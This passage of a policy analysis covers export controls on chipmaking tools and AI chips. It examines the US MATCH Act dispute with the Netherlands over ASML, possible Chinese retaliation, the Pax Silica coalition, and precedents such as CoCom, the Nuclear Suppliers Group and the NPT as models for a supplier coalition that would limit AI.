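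The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), but each member decides for itself whether to grant a license. Adding an item requires every member's consent and is usually possible only once a year. CSIS's survey of allied law found that an addition can take up to three years even when the process goes well. Russia is a member, so it can block any new control on chipmaking tools.

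Some members have tried what officials call "Wassenaar minus one," in which like-minded governments adopt the same new controls under their own laws. This gets around Russia's veto, but every government still has to persuade its own ministers and companies, and someone has to negotiate the technical details. According to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, the Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings, cut back staff contact with foreign governments and lost experts who negotiated earlier deals. A threat like the one in the MATCH Act might get allies to negotiate, but the United States might not have enough negotiators who know which tools matter.

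### The European campaign against the MATCH Act

The Dutch already control some of ASML's exports to China, and their main objection is to Washington deciding the limits for them. In November a Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On November 26 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). His priority was to get the act out of the annual defense bill, where the Dutch news agency ANP thought it was almost certain to pass (Dagblad010, *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML*, 2026).

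The Dutch parliament also wrote to Congress, warning that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological advantage Washington wants to protect (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). On December 4, Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026). He also planned to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami.

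At a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch. Germany has a direct stake, because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed," and that European controls had no leakage (Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026)). His claim about leakage is true only if the word means illegal exports, and the MATCH Act's supporters are mostly worried about sales that European law allows.

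Two days later, French President Emmanuel Macron said Europe had to show solidarity when a member state came under economic pressure, according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026). Brussels was also considering retaliation (The Hague Insider, *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation*, 2026). A European official cited by 葉 said the White House had told the EU only that the bill was Congress's initiative. That leaves the Europeans without a clear negotiating partner.

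ASML had sales of €32.7 billion in 2025. China accounted for 33 percent of that according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) and 27 percent according to CSIS, or roughly €9 billion to €11 billion. By late 2026 China's share had fallen to about a fifth. IO+ reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent. On 2025 sales, the lost revenue would be about €4.7 billion a year.

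ASML could survive that, especially since demand for AI chips is so high elsewhere. But the Netherlands would bear much of the cost of a policy whose goal it only partly shares. Reiners (2026) argues in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that European governments want to protect their industries from China but have no interest in undermining Chinese AI, which gives them an alternative to closed American models. In the two-supplier example, Europe would put a low value on denial. Washington would then have to offer more or threaten more, and the MATCH Act relies mostly on threats.

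The dispute has been less public in Asia. Japan's Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would face the same rules as ASML. South Korean companies have mixed interests, according to 고 (2026) in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*, because the act could make it harder for Samsung and SK Hynix to run their factories in China but could also hold back their Chinese rivals CXMT and YMTC. South Korea may therefore be easier to win over than the Netherlands, whose biggest company would lose customers without getting rid of a serious competitor.

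Reiners expects the White House to have some discretion over enforcement even if the act passes, and Trump has wanted good relations with Xi. Allies might therefore adopt a weak version of the rules and wait to see whether Washington objects. A later president could enforce the act much more strictly, so ASML would struggle to plan around it.

### What China can do to a supplier

China can punish countries that withhold tools. In the two-supplier example, suppose Washington penalizes B by 3 for selling and Beijing penalizes B by 2 for withholding. If A withholds, B now gets 1 either way, so the American penalty is no longer enough to make B prefer withholding.

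Beijing has built up the legal powers to do this. It has passed at least five laws on economic security since 2020, and in 2024 it created its own equivalent of the American Entity List. It can apply its controls to particular countries and to goods made abroad. In April 2026 it issued supply chain security regulations that combine its export controls and anti-sanctions rules in one framework. IO+ adds that if ASML cut off Chinese customers, it could face legal risks under China's Blocking Rules, which are meant to stop companies from obeying foreign sanctions.

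The Netherlands has already been through one such dispute. In the fall of 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of cheap, simple chips, partly because of American pressure. China retaliated, and carmakers couldn't quickly replace even these chips, so shortages shut down Honda factories in Mexico. China's rare earth controls that year also hit European companies, although Beijing was responding to the United States.

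China has been pressuring Japan for longer, over a different issue. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. In June 2026 Beijing put 20 Japanese organizations on its export control list and another 20 on a watch list (Hsiao, 2026, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*). The first group can't receive dual-use goods from China, and the second faces closer scrutiny. The official reason was to curb Japan's "re-militarization and nuclear ambitions" (China Daily, 2026, *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities*).

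In September China targeted Japan's chip suppliers by requiring importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical for depositing thin films on wafers, to pay deposits of up to 99.2 percent while it investigated alleged dumping (Chan and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*). Although the deposits were not retaliation for controls on chipmaking tools, they showed Japan what such retaliation could look like.

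Tokyo had expected more American support than it got, according to analysts in The Star's *China's pressure campaign tests Trump's commitment to Japan* (2026). That matters for export controls, because a supplier that expects to face retaliation alone has a good reason to keep selling to China. Washington and its allies could reduce this risk by sharing stockpiles of rare earths and compensating companies that lose sales. Promising this help would cost less than providing it, and the promise itself could deter China, which is less likely to retaliate if it expects retaliation to fail.

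China's leverage is limited because its fabs still need ASML's machines, parts and engineers. A fight with the Netherlands could end the service that Beijing wants to protect. Retaliation works best as a threat made before the supplier cuts China off. After a full cutoff, Beijing would have much less to lose by retaliating.

### Pax Silica does not bind its members

The United States already leads a group that resembles a supplier coalition, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to strengthen AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. The group grew from seven original signatories to 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank. The EU joined in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), and *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) lists the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea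 among the members that month. Taiwan had guest status at the founding (Elcano Royal Institute, *Pax Silica*).

In November, ten countries signed a further statement, the San Francisco Declaration. They included the United States, Japan, South Korea and Britain, but not the Netherlands or the EU. The declaration proposed five working groups, including one on technology security (Bureaucracy Times, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain*, 2026). It imposed no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

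A country can belong to Pax Silica and still sell tools to China. American officials have presented the group as a way to spread the benefits of AI. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, who leads it, said that "there's no ceiling to technology" (IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026)). This message probably made it easier to recruit members, but it is very different from MIRI's plan for a coalition that limits AI.

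Pax Silica could still become a useful way to pay suppliers for their cooperation, but so far it has little money. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, but Bureaucracy Times couldn't establish how much of that Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full sum would be about a twentieth of what ASML could lose in a year from a servicing ban.

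### What CoCom managed

The closest precedent for a supplier group is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. It had no treaty, but its members kept common lists, and any of them could veto another's request for an exception. They accepted this because they feared the Soviet army and depended on American protection. After the Soviet Union collapsed, they had much less reason to accept a veto, and members of CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, cannot veto each other's sales.

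CoCom was also vulnerable to a single defector. During the Korean War its members adopted stricter limits on trade with China than with the Soviet Union. In 1957 Britain decided the extra limits weren't worth the lost trade and dropped them, and other members soon followed.

The United States had trouble imposing its own rules even on close allies. In June 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The British and French governments ordered companies to honor their contracts, and Reagan lifted the restrictions that November.

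The MATCH Act relies on a similar claim of authority over foreign companies, but ASML is more dependent on the United States than the pipeline companies were. It gets lasers from its San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, and can't quickly replace them. Sanctions on Iran also suggest that companies may obey Washington even if their own governments tell them not to. When the United States restored those sanctions in 2018, the EU forbade European companies to comply, and most large ones left Iran anyway. But they had far more business to lose in America than in Iran, whereas ASML sold more to China than to the United States in 2025.

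The Toshiba–Kongsberg case shows that a company can break the rules even when its government accepts them. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the controllers. The export papers described simpler equipment. The main sale was worth only about $17 million, and CoCom learned of it from an employee of a trading company involved in the deal. Congress later barred Toshiba Machine from the American market for three years, and Japan increased its penalties for illegal exports.

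A supplier group therefore needs good enforcement in every member country as well as matching control lists. Whistleblower rewards might help, since neither government discovered the sale by itself. Lithography machines are easier to watch than milling machines because there are few of them and they need the manufacturer's engineers. But spare parts and software updates would be much easier to disguise than the machines.

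### Trading access for inspection

The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Its founders included the United States and the Soviet Union. They were enemies, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The group is the most encouraging precedent for an agreement that includes both the United States and China. But it depended on a shared fear, and the American and Chinese governments do not yet seem to fear superintelligence in the same way.

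The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines aren't legally binding, and the group has had trouble holding powerful members to them. China joined in 2004 and later agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan, which did not accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities. China said an earlier agreement covered the reactors. Any AI supplier group that exempts existing contracts should expect similar claims, because servicing contracts can run for years.

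Unlike CoCom, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) offers access to civilian technology in return for inspection, and nearly every country has joined. An AI agreement could offer chips on similar terms, but the exchange would be harder to police with chips and models than with nuclear fuel.

| | Reactor fuel | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the owner copy it? | No | No | Yes, at almost no cost |
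| Is there a safer civilian version? | Yes, usually uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, against about 90 percent for a bomb | Not for data centers; the same chips can run permitted or banned training | Partly, but users can strip safeguards from weights they hold |
| Can inspectors detect misuse from the item itself? | Often, by weighing and sampling it | No, they need records of what it computed | No |
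| Can a supplier take it back? | Yes | Yes, if the owner cooperates | No, since copies may remain |

Chips are easier to control than plutonium in some ways. They go out of date within years, while plutonium lasts for thousands, and very few companies can make chips. But the number of chips needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same, so inspectors would have to keep revising what counts as a dangerous quantity of chips.

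These differences suggest offering members chips in monitored data centers, or network access to models, before offering model weights. A supplier that changes its mind about network access can end it the same day.

### When a member builds up capacity and leaves

A country can also join an agreement to get technology and then leave. The NPT requires only three months' notice to withdraw. North Korea joined in 1985, partly because the Soviet Union had promised it power reactors. It announced its final withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

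When the United States agrees to supply nuclear technology to a country without nuclear weapons, American law requires the agreement to let Washington demand its material and equipment back if the buyer tests a bomb or ends its inspection agreement. MIRI's draft has a similar rule for chipmaking tools, but a departing country could refuse to obey either one.

By a rough calculation, a country that refused and left with ten immersion DUV machines could make about 20 million working AI dies over five years. This assumes that each machine can support 600,000 dies a year and that, without service, the country loses a fifth of its remaining machines every year, which gives it about 34 machine-years of work. Even if poor calibration halved the yield after the first year, it could make about 13 million dies. A member that had bought a million finished chips would leave with only those chips.

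The coalition could reduce this risk by selling members chips instead of tools, or by spreading the steps of chipmaking among several countries so that no member can do them all. It could also keep spare parts and service engineers outside the country that uses the tools. These terms would make membership less attractive to countries that want their own chip industry, possibly including some that the coalition most needs.

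A departing supplier would pose a different problem because it would already know how to make the tools. The Netherlands couldn't equip China on its own, since ASML depends on lasers from San Diego and lenses from Germany. Germany's support for the Dutch against the MATCH Act therefore matters more than the other countries' votes. If Germany and the Netherlands both left the supplier group, Washington could still withhold the lasers, but ASML would have a strong reason to find another source.
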